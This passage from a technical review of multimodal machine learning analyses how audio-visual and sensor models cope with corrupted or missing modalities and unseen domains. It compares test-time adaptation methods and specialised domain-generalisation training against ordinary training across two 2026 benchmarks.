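The attention weights changed as intended. The average weight from sound to picture fell from 30.2 ten-thousandths on clean clips to 23.6 in fog, while the weight from picture to sound rose from 3.7 to 5.1. When traffic noise was added to the sound instead, the weight from sound to picture rose to 35.9. A fixed average of two classifiers cannot adjust like this, so it passes on half of an error in one sensor, as the average of camera and radar did above. Without adaptation, a model that used a fixed average scored 52.2 per cent on Kinetics with corrupted video,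 while one that fused with attention scored 59.9. But on a foggy subset of the same data, Yang and colleagues found that both the fixed average and ordinary attention were less accurate than a prediction from a single modality.

When both modalities are corrupted, attention cannot give more weight to a clean one, and confident predictions are less often correct. Maharana and colleagues compared several methods in all three situations.

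| Test set | Method | Accuracy, both corrupted | Loss, video | Loss, audio | Loss, both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound-2C | None | 35.54% | 9.46 | 15.02 | 29.94 | 5.5 |
| VGGSound-2C | TENT | 19.09% | 9.88 | 36.60 | 46.41 | −0.1 |
| VGGSound-2C | READ | 38.74% | 10.32 | 12.21 | 26.76 | 4.2 |
| VGGSound-2C | AV2C | 44.06% | 10.27 | 10.74 | 21.44 | 0.4 |
| Kinetics-2C | None | 58.15% | 12.64 | 7.07 | 29.95 | 10.2 |
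| Kinetics-2C | TENT | 58.30% | 11.69 | 6.58 | 29.80 | 11.5 |
| Kinetics-2C | READ | 62.30% | 11.08 | 5.79 | 25.80 | 8.9 |
| Kinetics-2C | AV2C | 62.33% | 10.89 | 6.89 | 25.77 | 8.0 |

On VGGSound-2C, READ recovered 19 per cent of the accuracy lost to corrupted audio but only 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to joint corruption. It also did worse than no adaptation on four of the 15 corruption types, including "underwater", where accuracy fell from 42.19 to 25.67 per cent. On Kinetics-2C, however, READ improved accuracy on every type, and it gained more when both modalities were corrupted (about 4 points) than when only one was. READ is therefore less reliable under joint corruption, but it usually still improves accuracy.

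Maharana's group attributes the weakness to a drift in attention. Under Gaussian noise on VGGSound-2C, the attention weight from sound to picture rose from 13.09 to 20.04 over 100 steps, although sound carries more of the relevant information in this dataset. Yet READ helped most under Gaussian noise, raising accuracy from 20.39 to 38.30 per cent. The group's method, AV2C, shifted attention towards the sound and scored almost the same, at 38.34 per cent. This example is therefore poor evidence that the drift does harm, though it may do so under other corruptions.

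AV2C updates the same attention parameters as READ, but it learns only from low-entropy predictions and skips clips whose predictions resemble the recent average. On VGGSound-2C this nearly removed the interaction, so corrupting both modalities lowered accuracy by little more than the sum of the drops from corrupting each alone. Part of the extra loss there therefore occurred because the model failed to use evidence that was still present. On Kinetics-2C most of the interaction remained. TENT's near-zero interaction does not show that it handles joint corruption well, since its accuracy had already fallen to 28.90 per cent with corrupted audio alone.

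Example selection seems to matter at least as much as attention. EATA, a method designed for a single modality, also gives more weight to low-entropy examples but updates the normalisation layers. It reached 42.98 per cent on VGGSound-2C, ahead of READ and close to AV2C. Wang, Lyu and Ding (2025), in *Partition-Then-Adapt*, likewise argue that earlier methods fail under simultaneous shift because reliable examples are hard to find in a batch.

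Guo and Jin (2025), in *Smoothing the Shift*, address this difficulty by changing the order in which a model adapts to examples. They found that a model adapted better to severe damage (several corrupted modalities or a missing one) if it had first adapted to clips with a single corrupted modality. Their method, SuMi, therefore starts with examples whose internal representations look typical and gradually admits the rest. It also favours examples on which the fused prediction is confident but the single-modality predictions are not, because such examples depend on both modalities. Guo and Jin report consistent gains over earlier methods. When Maharana and colleagues tested SuMi, it raised accuracy on Kinetics-2C to 60.94 per cent but left accuracy on VGGSound-2C unchanged at 35.56 per cent. They used a learning rate ten times lower on VGGSound-2C, which may partly explain the difference.

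A deployed system may meet one kind of damage after another, and errors then accumulate. *Audio-Visual Continual Test-Time Adaptation without Forgetting* (2026) argues that shifts in both modalities make this worse. When Maharana's group adapted models without resetting them between kinds of damage, the results fit that argument. On Kinetics-2C, READ averaged 33.85 per cent accuracy and SuMi 17.79, compared with 58.15 for the unadapted model and 59.75 for AV2C.

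Adaptation can also make performance worse when a modality is missing. In *Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (2026), the unadapted CAV-MAE model averaged 47.6 per cent over tests with missing inputs, while READ averaged 44.4 and TENT 44.3. When 90 per cent of clips had no sound, the unadapted model scored 32.8 and READ 18.0. The paper's method tests each modality for corruption, then updates only the fusion layer and the corrupted modality's encoder. *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift* (2026) also compares the reliability of the modalities before fusing them. *Attention Bootstrapping for Multi-Modal Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) focuses instead on the mismatch that a shift creates between modalities.

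### Losing a modality in an unseen domain

Adding noise to one modality of a clip like those seen in training is a mild test of whether the other can make up for it, because the clean modality still behaves as it did in training. In an unseen domain, the remaining modality has shifted too. Dong and colleagues tested this on HAC, a dataset of seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. They trained models with nine methods on two of these domains and tested them on the third, then removed the sound or the video at test time.

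Video can make up for missing sound on this task, but not the reverse. Removing the sound lowered accuracy by between 0.32 and 3.20 points, depending on the training method, while removing the video lowered it by between 36.50 and 43.93. With sound alone, an ERM model fell from 68.93 per cent to 28.54 per cent; guessing among the seven actions would give about 14 per cent.

A weak audio encoder could explain this, so Dong's group trained an audio-only model with a much stronger encoder, a Transformer for spectrograms. It reached 28.51 per cent, against 66.75 per cent for a video-only model. The gap therefore comes mostly from the data. Sleeping, for example, may make no sound, and a cartoon's soundtrack may be music.

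The video-only model also provides the single-modality baseline that the redundancy view needs.

| Test domain | Trained on video only | Trained and tested on video and sound | Trained on both, tested without sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 77.39% | 75.91% | 78.88% |
| Animals | 74.82% | 77.48% | 74.72% |
| Cartoons | 48.03% | 53.40% | 47.70% |
| Mean | 66.75% | 68.93% | 67.10% |

Adding sound raised average accuracy by 2.2 points. The gain was 5.4 points on cartoons, where the pictures differ most from the training data. On humans, sound lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and the fused model did 3 points better without the sound. The fused models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.8 points across runs, so only the gain on cartoons is clear. Sound offers some protection against a change of visual style, but very little against the loss of the video.

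A damaged modality can reduce accuracy more than a missing one. When Dong's group added wind noise to the audio, seven of the nine methods lost 0.2 to 1.5 points more than they did without any sound. These differences are small, but as with the foggy clips of Yang's group, an input that was no longer useful still affected the fused model. Blurring the video lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points. Dong's group did not combine blur with wind on HAC, so how the two interact in an unseen domain is still unknown.

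Other tasks have a different dominant modality. In the motor data, the model uses a vibration sensor and a microphone to identify which of six conditions a machine is in. When methods were trained at one speed and tested at another, removing the vibration signal lowered every method's accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Removing the microphone had no consistent effect. One method rose from 56.08 to 67.58 per cent, while another fell from 63.33 to 16.16, which is about chance. The method that fell was the most accurate of the nine with both sensors and lost the least without the vibration signal, so an engineer could not have predicted its dependence on the microphone from either result.

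Text is often the most useful modality in sentiment analysis. But when Dong and colleagues trained models on English videos and tested them on Chinese ones, removing the text left accuracy unchanged for one method and raised it for the other eight, by up to 3.33 points. Removing the sound lowered accuracy by up to 30.20 points. The group concludes that the text became unreliable in the new language while voices and faces remained useful. This is plausible, but accuracy was 60 to 70 per cent on a choice between positive and negative, so the models without text might simply have chosen the more common label more often. Comparing them with a model that always gives that label would show whether they did.

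These results considerably limit the redundancy view. A second modality protects a model if that modality is sufficient for the task in the new conditions and the fusion step shifts weight to it. Both conditions can hold on clips with one corrupted track. On HAC, the sound is not sufficient by itself, and in the Chinese videos the models kept using text that did not help them. An engineer can tell little about either condition from the number of sensors. They have to measure how well each modality performs alone in the new domain, which requires at least some labelled data from that domain.

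### A third modality and competition in training

If redundancy were the main effect, adding a third modality should raise accuracy or at least not lower it. The third modality in the action datasets is optical flow, the pattern of movement computed from successive video frames. On HAC, the ERM model was 68.93 per cent accurate with video and sound and 67.89 per cent with all three. Four of the nine methods did worse with three modalities than with their best pair. In recordings from unseen kitchens, eight of the nine did better with all three than with video and flow, by up to 3.4 points, though ERM gained only 0.14.

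Part of the reason may be that flow is computed from the same frames as the video. If a cartoon's drawing style misleads the video encoder, its jerky movement may mislead the flow encoder on the same clip. Modalities with correlated errors add little to one another. Dong and colleagues emphasise a different cause, modality competition, in which one modality keeps another from being learned well during joint training.

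Competition follows from the way training works. Take a model that adds a video score $s_V$ and a sound score $s_A$ and converts the sum into the probability $p$ of the right answer. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, and a yes-or-no label, the slope of the loss with respect to either score has size

$$1-p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_V+s_A)}}.$$

Both scores start at zero, so $1-p$ is 0.5. Suppose the video encoder learns quickly and reaches a score of 3 before the sound encoder has learned anything. Then $1-p$ drops to 0.047, and the sound encoder receives about a tenth of its original training signal. The fused model does well in training, so the problem isn't visible in the average loss and appears only when the video fails.

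Yang and colleagues review earlier research that found that modalities converge at different rates and that the more informative one can dominate learning. In the HAC experiments, three methods designed to reduce competition between modalities gained 1.36, 0.59 and 0.92 points from the third modality. Dong's group takes this as evidence that competition is the main obstacle, but the gains are no larger than typical differences between training runs, and two of the other six methods also improved. Competition cannot be the main problem for sound on HAC, because a sound encoder trained without video did no better than the sound branch of the fused model.

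Random modality dropout, a simple remedy, hides one modality on randomly chosen training examples and leaves the other examples complete. When it hides the video, $s_V$ no longer reduces the loss, and the sound encoder receives its full training signal. Dong's group added this method to ERM and tested the combination on HAC.

| Input at test time | ERM | ERM with modality dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Video and sound | 68.93% | 68.88% |
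| Video only | 67.10% | 68.17% |
| Sound only | 28.54% | 32.68% |

The improvement on sound alone appeared in all three test domains, with almost no loss of performance when both inputs were present. Dropout needs no data from the new domain and does not change the model at test time, so it is easy to recommend wherever a sensor may fail completely. The model still lost 36 points without video. Dropout can make an encoder learn what its modality contains, but it cannot add information that the soundtrack lacks. Dropout also prepares a model only for an absent input. A blurred camera or a noisy microphone still delivers a signal, and the model has to infer that the signal has become less reliable.

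## Whether specialised training methods beat ordinary training

Modality dropout is a small change to ERM, but researchers have also proposed more elaborate training methods for domain generalisation with several modalities. Their papers usually report large gains over ordinary training. In 2026 two groups tested such methods under common conditions, and both named their benchmark MMDG-Bench. Dong and colleagues concluded that specialised methods bring only marginal gains over ERM, while Zhan and colleagues concluded that domain-generalisation techniques bring consistent gains.

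### The datasets and the test

Both groups used two collections of video clips with sound and optical flow. Their subset of EPIC-Kitchens has 10,094 clips of eight actions, such as cutting and pouring, filmed with wearable cameras in three kitchens. HAC has 3,381 clips, of which 1,387 show humans, 906 show animals and 1,088 show cartoon characters.

Dong and colleagues added two other kinds of task. The first uses HUST Motor, the source of the motor data in the previous section, which has four domains, one for each rotation speed. The second is sentiment analysis, where each dataset is a domain: CMU-MOSI (2,199 English clips), the much larger CMU-MOSEI, also in English, and CH-SIMS (2,281 clips from Chinese films and television). Zhan and colleagues added face anti-spoofing, in which a system uses colour, depth and infrared images to tell a live face from a fake, such as a printed photograph.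 Its domains are also three datasets, and its score is an error rate, the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of real faces rejected, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

Both groups used leave-one-domain-out tests, in which each domain in turn is held out for testing, a model is trained on the others, and the scores are averaged. Dong's group also trained models on one domain at a time. In total, the group trained 7,402 networks across 95 tasks, 30 with several training domains and 65 with one.

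All nine methods, including ERM, used the same encoders, optimisers and training budgets. For each method and dataset, the group tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, chose among them using held-out data from the training domains, and averaged three runs with different random seeds. Their list of settings to search has no entry for ERM, so only the specialised methods could benefit from a choice of eleven configurations, which if anything favours them.

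### Four ways to change the training

*SimMMDG* (Dong, Nejjar and colleagues, 2023) splits each modality's representation into two parts, one for information the modalities share and one for information specific to that modality. A contrastive loss pulls together the shared parts of clips with the same label, whatever their modality or domain. A second loss pushes the specific part away from the shared part, and a third trains small networks to predict one modality's representation from another's.

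A theorem in the same paper explains why making the modalities' representations fully identical would be a mistake. It would raise the lowest achievable loss by at least

$$\max_i I(X_i;Y) - \min_i I(X_i;Y),$$

because identical representations can contain only what the least informative modality has to offer. If the video carries 1.5 nats about the action and the sound 0.5, the cost is at least 1 nat. On the kitchen clips, the full method reached 63.24 per cent, and a version without the split 59.09.

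MOOSA builds on SimMMDG with two self-supervised tasks, which need no labels. In one task, the network has to translate a partly hidden representation of one modality into another. In the other, it has to put shuffled pieces from several modalities back in order. The survey *Advances in Multimodal Adaptation and Generalization* notes that MOOSA was designed for a harder problem, in which the test data can contain classes absent from training.

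JAT is the adversarial method of Li, Wan and colleagues, which hides the domain from an auxiliary classifier. It does this by reversing a gradient. The auxiliary classifier learns to tell which kitchen a clip comes from, and the encoder's parameters $\theta$ move the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{action}} - \lambda\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{domain}}\right).$$

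Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the encoder to remove information about the kitchen. Some of that information may be useful. If people in one kitchen mostly wash up, a representation that hides the kitchen may also lose information about washing.

MBCD, by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balanced Collaborative Distillation for Multi-Modal Domain Generalization*, trains a student network with the help of a teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's,

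$$\Theta^{\text{teacher}}_t = \beta\,\Theta^{\text{teacher}}_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\Theta_t,$$

which with $\beta = 0.999$ covers roughly the last thousand training steps. The student learns to match the teacher's fused prediction, both with its own fused prediction and with each modality alone. MBCD also hides whichever modality is ahead. If the video branch has an average confidence of 0.9 and the sound branch 0.6, their ratio is 1.5, and the method drops the video with probability $\tanh(1.5-1) \approx 0.46$. This adaptive rule adds little to ordinary dropout. On HAC with sound and flow, accuracy was 57.43 per cent without dropout, 58.88 with a fixed rate of one half and 59.48 with the adaptive rate.

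The remaining four specialised methods, RNA-Net, CMRF, NEL and GMP, mainly try to stop one modality from dominating the others.

### Whether the gains are marginal

The table gives Dong and colleagues' results with several training domains. The action datasets use video and sound, and the gains are in percentage points.

| Data | ERM | Best specialised method | Its gain | Average gain of all eight | Oracle |
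|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | 59.78% | 64.87% (MBCD) | 5.09 | 2.97 | 71.05% |
| HAC | 68.93% | 70.95% (MOOSA) | 2.02 | 0.63 | 92.81% |
| HUST Motor | 69.90% | 78.23% (MOOSA) | 8.33 | 3.26 | 99.87% |
| Sentiment | 65.63% | 66.60% (MOOSA) | 0.97 | −1.32 | 75.22% |

"Marginal" is a fair description of MOOSA's advantage over ERM on HAC and sentiment. On HAC, the group describes the 2.02-point gain as comparable to the standard deviation of single runs, which was 1.59 points for ERM and 1.26 for MOOSA. Averages of three runs vary less, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points. MOOSA also beat ERM with each of the three seeds, so the gain on HAC is probably real but small. On sentiment, MOOSA gained 2.4 points on the Chinese clips and lost 0.45 on CMU-MOSEI.

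Chance in training is an unlikely explanation for the five-point gain over ERM on EPIC-Kitchens. Dong's group did not report how much these results vary between random seeds, but Wang and colleagues ran ERM and MBCD on the same dataset and found standard deviations per kitchen of 0.6 to 1.7 points for ERM and 0.2 to 0.5 for MBCD. With similar variation here, the standard error of the difference would be under one point. Across all four combinations of video, sound and flow, specialised methods beat ERM in 31 of 32 comparisons, though these are far from independent because they share the same three kitchens and the same ERM runs.

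It does not fit HUST Motor either, where MOOSA gained between 6.75 and 9.08 points at all four speeds, although no estimate of seed noise is available for these results. The choice of method also matters a great deal, since MBCD, the best method on the kitchen data, came last on HUST Motor and did worse than ERM.

With a single training domain, the best specialised method still beat ordinary training (ERM) by 5.75 points on the kitchen data, 2.95 on HAC and 5.57 on the motor data.

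Dong and colleagues rightly stress that no method wins everywhere, but MOOSA came first on three of the four rows above and second on the other, so it is a reasonable starting point for a developer. The stronger objection is that its advantage depends on the encoders. When they replaced the convolutional encoders with transformers and retested five methods, MOOSA fell below ERM on both action datasets. The best gain in the kitchens shrank from 5.09 points to 0.69, well within the noise, and the best gain on HAC was 1.50 points.

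The distance to the oracle is hard to interpret. In the first kitchen, the oracle scored only 60.23 per cent with video and sound, barely above ERM's 57.47. That kitchen has the fewest clips, so the oracle may have had too little training data. The motor dataset has 163,840 readings for each combination of fault and speed, which is 6.4 seconds of recording at 25,600 readings per second. The oracle therefore seems to have been trained and tested on pieces of the same short recordings, so its 99.87 per cent is weak evidence of what a model could achieve on another recording of the motor at the same speed.

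Average accuracy also hides a failure that no method fixed. On HAC, all nine methods had trouble recognising drinking. They got 43 to 58 per cent of cases right for humans, 9 to 16 per cent for animals and 3 to 25 per cent for cartoons. MOOSA, the best method on average, had the lowest score for cartoons.

Higher accuracy did not bring more useful confidence scores either. One measure of their usefulness is the probability that a correct prediction gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with 50 per cent being no better than chance. On HAC, SimMMDG scored best at 82.6 per cent, ERM scored 81.2 and CMRF came last at 79.0, although CMRF was slightly more accurate than ERM. On a transfer between two motor speeds, SimMMDG was worst at 60.2 per cent and MBCD best at 84.6. Someone who wants a system to pass doubtful cases to a person therefore cannot choose a method by its accuracy.

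### How much depends on the baseline

The original papers reported much larger gains than Dong's benchmark did. In 2023, Dong and colleagues reported that SimMMDG beat ordinary training by 9.90 points on the kitchen data, using video and sound. In the 2026 benchmark, the lead was 3.66 points. SimMMDG scored almost the same both times (63.24 and 63.44 per cent), but the score for ordinary training rose from 53.34 to 59.78 per cent.

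Four papers have now published results for ordinary training with video, sound and flow and convolutional encoders on these two datasets.

| Source | EPIC-Kitchens, ordinary training | EPIC-Kitchens, best method | HAC, ordinary training | HAC, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 2023 | 57.61% | 67.19% | 63.95% | 71.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 50.55% | 67.58% | 62.87% | 71.62% |
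| Zhan and colleagues, 2026 | 62.04% | 66.98% | 65.52% | 71.83% |
| Dong and colleagues, 2026 | 63.02% | 68.09% | 67.89% | 71.41% |

The best results come from four different methods but differ by only about one point on the kitchen data and less than one on HAC. The baselines differ by 12.5 and 5 points, respectively. Reported progress therefore varies mostly because some researchers trained the ordinary model better than others did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 results suggested the same for images.

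Some gains also come from general techniques that are not specific to multimodal learning. Wang and colleagues tested the components of MBCD on kitchen clips with sound and optical flow. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 56.47 per cent, averaging the weights over training steps raised this to 60.94, and the complete method reached 63.08. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from weight averaging, which can also be added to ERM. Wang and colleagues argue that plain averaging favours the modality that learns fastest, and the further 2.14 points from the other components are consistent with this. Still, ERM with weight averaging would be a fairer baseline for MBCD than ERM alone.

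### Aligning domains before or after fusion

Zhan and colleagues built their own methods from standard parts. Their training objective has three terms,

$$\text{average loss} + \lambda_m\,\Omega_{\text{modality}} + \lambda_d\,\Omega_{\text{domain}},$$

where the first penalty grows with the differences between modalities, the second with the differences between domains, and the $\lambda$s set their weight. For the modalities, they always use the same package, called MM. It includes SimMMDG's contrastive and translation losses, a scheme that gives less weight to a modality that overfits, and fusion through a narrow attention layer. For the domains, they either add nothing (MM+ERM) or add one of four techniques. Mixup trains on blends of two examples and their labels. MMD, short for maximum mean discrepancy, penalises differences between the feature distributions of the training domains. The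 other two are a contrastive loss across domains and MIRO, which is based on mutual information.

They apply the parts in two orders. D2M ("domain generalisation, then multimodal learning") aligns the domains before fusion, and M2D aligns them afterwards.

Zhan and colleagues compare their variants mainly with earlier methods, and the variants usually do better. MM+ERM already contains all the multimodal techniques, so this comparison does not show that the domain techniques are responsible. The table separates the two contributions, using the order the group recommends for each dataset. For MMD with convolutional encoders on HAC, the table gives 71.10, the average of the three domain scores, instead of the 72.12 printed in the paper.

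| Test | Plain pooling | MM+ERM | Best added domain technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, convolutional, D2M | 62.04% | 66.33% | 66.98% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, transformer, D2M | 61.20% | 66.39% | 69.06% |
| HAC, convolutional, M2D | 65.52% | 71.83% | 71.10% |
| HAC, transformer, M2D | 78.88% | 79.86% | 80.26% |
| Anti-spoofing (error), M2D | not tested | 19.13% | 14.40% |

In all four action tests, the multimodal package raised accuracy more than the best domain technique did. With convolutional encoders, the package added 4.3 points on the kitchen data and 6.3 on HAC, while the best technique added 0.65 points on the kitchen data and lowered accuracy by 0.73 on HAC. The techniques did better with transformers on the kitchen data, where all four helped and the best added 2.67 points. Across both datasets, both orders and both kinds of encoder, adding a technique raised accuracy in only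 18 of 32 comparisons, and one of those gains was 0.01 points.

The package does not reliably help either. On HAC with transformers, all five D2M variants scored between 74.2 and 76.7 per cent, below the 78.9 per cent for plain pooling.

Anti-spoofing provides the strongest evidence for a domain technique. Adding MMD under M2D cut the error by a quarter, from 19.13 to 14.40 per cent, but under the reverse order, D2M, it raised the error from 18.70 to 22.45 per cent. Much of the difference comes from one test dataset, WMCA, where MM+ERM had error rates of 41 to 45 per cent, not far from guessing. On WMCA, MMD reduced the error to 32.63 per cent under M2D and raised it to 55.47 per cent under D2M. Zhan and colleagues do not report variation between runs for these scores, so it is unclear how much of this would recur with new seeds.

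### A score for choosing the order

To judge whether the relation between modalities is stable enough across domains for D2M, the group proposes a score called CMRS. For each domain $d$, they run the clips through fixed encoders and average the representations of each class in each modality. They then fill in a matrix $M^{(d)}$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ says how closely class $i$ in one modality resembles class $j$ in the other. For sound and video, one entry relates the typical sound of running to the typical picture of swimming. The score is the average rank correlation between the matrices of two domains,

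$$\text{CMRS} = \frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}} \sum_{d<d'} \operatorname{Spearman}\!\left(M^{(d)}, M^{(d')}\right),$$

and equals 1 if the entries have the same order of size in every domain.

| Modalities | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and flow | 0.802 ± 0.055 | 0.700 ± 0.176 |
| Video and sound | 0.748 ± 0.052 | 0.710 ± 0.150 |
| Video and flow | 0.831 ± 0.090 | 0.805 ± 0.045 |

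The scores are consistent with the results, in which D2M did better in the kitchens and M2D did better on HAC. But the differences of 0.03 to 0.10 are small compared with the spread between pairs of domains, and each average covers only three pairs. Video and flow on HAC even score higher than video and sound in the kitchens. The group had to use a different formula for anti-spoofing because it has only two classes, so its low score of 0.557 is not on the same scale as the others.

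The accuracies that the score is meant to explain are also unstable. Averaged over the five variants, D2M led on the kitchen data by just under 2 points with convolutional encoders and by 2.5 with transformers, while M2D led on HAC by 0.4 points with convolutional encoders and by 4.2 with transformers. For MM+ERM with transformers, nearly all of M2D's lead on HAC came from cartoons, where it scored 62.13 per cent against D2M's 51.75. On humans and animals, the two orders were within a point of each other. In anti-spoofing, M2D leads only if MMD is included. The other four variants average 18.7 per cent error under M2D and 18.5 under D2M.

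Two of the group's own side experiments reverse the advice. The main results use an optimiser designed to find flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. With AdamW, a more common optimiser, transformers on the kitchen data scored 67.30 per cent under M2D and 60.72 under D2M. On HAC, D2M slightly beat M2D (66.93 against 66.79 per cent) when the group trained more layers of the convolutional encoders. An engineer would do better to try both orders on held-out training domains than to rely on the score.

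CMRS also misses the kind of change that its name suggests, because it is calculated from class averages in each modality. Swapping the soundtracks among all clips of running would not change it, so it cannot detect a dependence shift within a class, such as footsteps that no longer match the visible steps.

### How far the two benchmarks conflict

On EPIC-Kitchens, with three modalities and convolutional encoders, the best method beat plain pooling by 5.07 points in Dong's benchmark and 4.94 in Zhan's. Although these gains are similar, one group calls such gains marginal and the other calls them clear. The best gains differed more on HAC, at 3.5 points in Dong's benchmark and 6.3 in Zhan's, partly because Zhan's baseline was weaker.

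Both benchmarks include the specialised methods SimMMDG, CMRF and JAT. On the kitchen data, these gained 5.1, 4.1 and 2.9 points respectively in Dong's tests, but 2.8, 2.1 and 2.7 in Zhan's. Each method also gained less in Zhan's tests on HAC. Dong's group therefore recorded larger gains for these existing methods, even though it reached the more pessimistic conclusion.

The cause of the gains is still disputed. Zhan and colleagues credit explicit domain generalisation, but in their own tables most of the gain comes from better multimodal training. Dong's results fit that explanation. JAT, which uses domain labels to align the domains, gained less than SimMMDG, which needs none, in three of the four rows of results above, and gained more only on sentiment.

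### Gains without any shift

In *SimMMDG*'s own experiments, the method helped slightly more on familiar data than on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what a method that handles shift should do. It beat ordinary training by 11.5 points when the three kitchens were mixed, so that training and test clips came from the same places, and by 9.9 points in an unseen kitchen.

The same question arises for FaShift, which Hu and colleagues published in October 2026 and which relies on the factor swaps described earlier. It divides a fused representation into six or eight factors and swaps each factor $k$ between speakers, using the average from eight or fewer similar clips as the replacement. It then computes the relative spread of the resulting changes in prediction, $\Delta_k$, over pairs of speakers,

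$$V_k = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta_k}{\text{mean of } \Delta_k}.$$

Factors with little effect on the prediction get weight 0, those with a steady effect keep weight 1, and the rest get a weight in between. The group set the threshold for $V_k$ at 0.6, so a factor that changes predictions by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for three pairs of speakers counts as steady ($V_k \approx 0.2$), but one that changes them by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 does not ($V_k \approx 0.65$).

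FaShift beat the best earlier results by 1.5 to 2.5 points on shifted versions of three sentiment datasets. It used a different, large pretrained encoder, so a better test of the training method is to compare it with the same model trained with every factor's weight fixed at 1.

| Data | All factors kept | FaShift | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI, ordinary test | 84.6% | 88.2% | 3.6 |
| CMU-MOSEI, shifted test | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 |
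| CH-SIMS, ordinary test | 75.9% | 83.3% | 7.4 |
| CH-SIMS, shifted test | 70.3% | 73.7% | 3.4 |

Giving all factors one shared weight brought almost no gain on the shifted tests, which supports Hu and colleagues' case for treating factors differently. But on CH-SIMS the full method's gain was twice as large without the shift as with it, so the loss from shift grew from 5.6 to 9.6 points. The size of the gains is also surprising, since the method reweights only a handful of factors in an already trained model. Accuracy is sensitive to the number of factors, falling on shifted CMU-MOSEI data from 79.5 per cent with six to 75.1 per cent with eight.

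FaShift can also fail to detect that a cue's meaning changes between speakers, because $\Delta_k$ compares two predictions of the same model and never uses the true label. If a smile goes with pleasure for one speaker and annoyance for another, as with the reversed faces earlier, the model may respond to it equally strongly in both cases. FaShift would then count the smile as steady and keep it.

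*GeoDINO* (2026), a method from November for labelling land cover in satellite and aerial images, adds height maps to the images and hides one modality at random during training. Performance is measured by the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over classes. On this measure, GeoDINO improved on earlier methods by an average of 1.23 per cent on eight tasks with a new region, new spectral bands or both, and by 1.20 per cent on five tasks without a shift. The two comparisons involve different rival methods, but the similar gains suggest that GeoDINO makes better use of the two modalities in general. The method is useful, but its results are weak evidence that joint shift needs its own training method.

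## Whether broader training data removes the problem

A developer who doubts that a special training method is worth the effort can collect data from more places instead. Dong and colleagues compared the two options using their results with one source domain and with several. The table gives ERM's accuracy with two modalities. For each test domain, the "best single source" column uses the source that turned out to give the highest accuracy.

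| Data | Average single source | Best single source | All other domains | Further gain from the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | 51.25% | 52.75% | 59.78% | 5.09 |
| HAC | 61.54% | 62.86% | 68.93% | 2.02 |
| HUST Motor | 42.63% | 65.67% | 69.90% | 8.33 |

Training on all the other domains together scored higher than the average for training on a single one, by 8.53 points on the kitchen data, 7.39 on HAC and 27.27 on the motor data. Each gain was larger than the gain from the best change of method.

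The motor figure is inflated because the average includes some very poor sources. One model trained at a single speed scored 4.92 per cent at another. If the domains are numbered from slow to fast, these were the lowest and highest speeds, and the best source was always a neighbouring speed, which an engineer might well have chosen. Compared with the best single source, pooling added only 4.23 points on the motor data, about half of what the best method added, and it lowered accuracy in the first motor domain from 50.00 to 42.25 per cent. The motor comparison also adds two domains at once, so it cannot support the group's claim that one additional domain helps more than any specialised method. On the kitchen data and HAC, that claim holds even against the best single source.

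The comparison does not separate diversity from quantity, because adding a second kitchen doubles the average number of clips and adding two motor speeds triples the amount of data. The kitchens differ in size, however, which allows a rough check. When the second kitchen was the test domain, ERM scored 51.07 per cent after training on the first kitchen (1,978 clips), 56.13 after training on the third (4,871 clips) and 61.20 after training on both. Training on the larger kitchen instead of the smaller one raised the score by about 5 points with 146 per cent more clips, while adding the smaller kitchen to the larger one raised it by about another 5 with only 41 per cent more. Results for the other two test kitchens are similar, which suggests that variety helps independently of quantity, although one training kitchen may simply resemble the test kitchen more than another does.

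The specialised methods still outperformed ERM on average when training covered more domains. Averaged over all eight methods, the gain on the kitchen data was 3.2 points with one source kitchen and 3.0 with two. On HAC it was 0.6 in both cases, and on the motor data it rose from 3.0 to 3.3. A developer who can both add data and use a better method can therefore expect to benefit from each.

### Diversity at a fixed number of examples

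Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ran a better controlled test on images in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. They trained CLIP models from scratch on captioned photographs, with or without clip art, paintings, sketches and other styles, and kept the size of the training set roughly constant. The table shows the models' accuracy on sketches from a fixed group of classes when they had to choose among all the classes in the dataset.

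| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes in the dataset | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside the dataset | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Including other styles in the training data closed a little over two fifths of the performance gap between training on photographs alone and training on sketches of the tested classes. The number of examples hardly changed, so this is good evidence that diversity itself helps. But on Quickdraw, a collection of very simple drawings, the models failed even after training on all the other styles.

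In the third row, training on sketches of some classes slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the rest, so broader coverage does not always help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learned a shortcut: a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen sketched. Sketches of classes that were not possible answers could not mislead the model in this way, and training on them raised accuracy by 8.8 points compared with the third row. Partial coverage can create a misleading relation between style and label, like the one between faces and moods in the voice-and-face example.

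### Pretrained models without further training

Models trained on web data learn from far more varied examples than two kitchens can provide. Dong's group tested versions of CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL without training them on the source domains. Qwen2.5-VL is an open model that answers questions about images and video. Two rows show results for ERM, one with the convolutional encoders used in most of the benchmark and the other with transformers.

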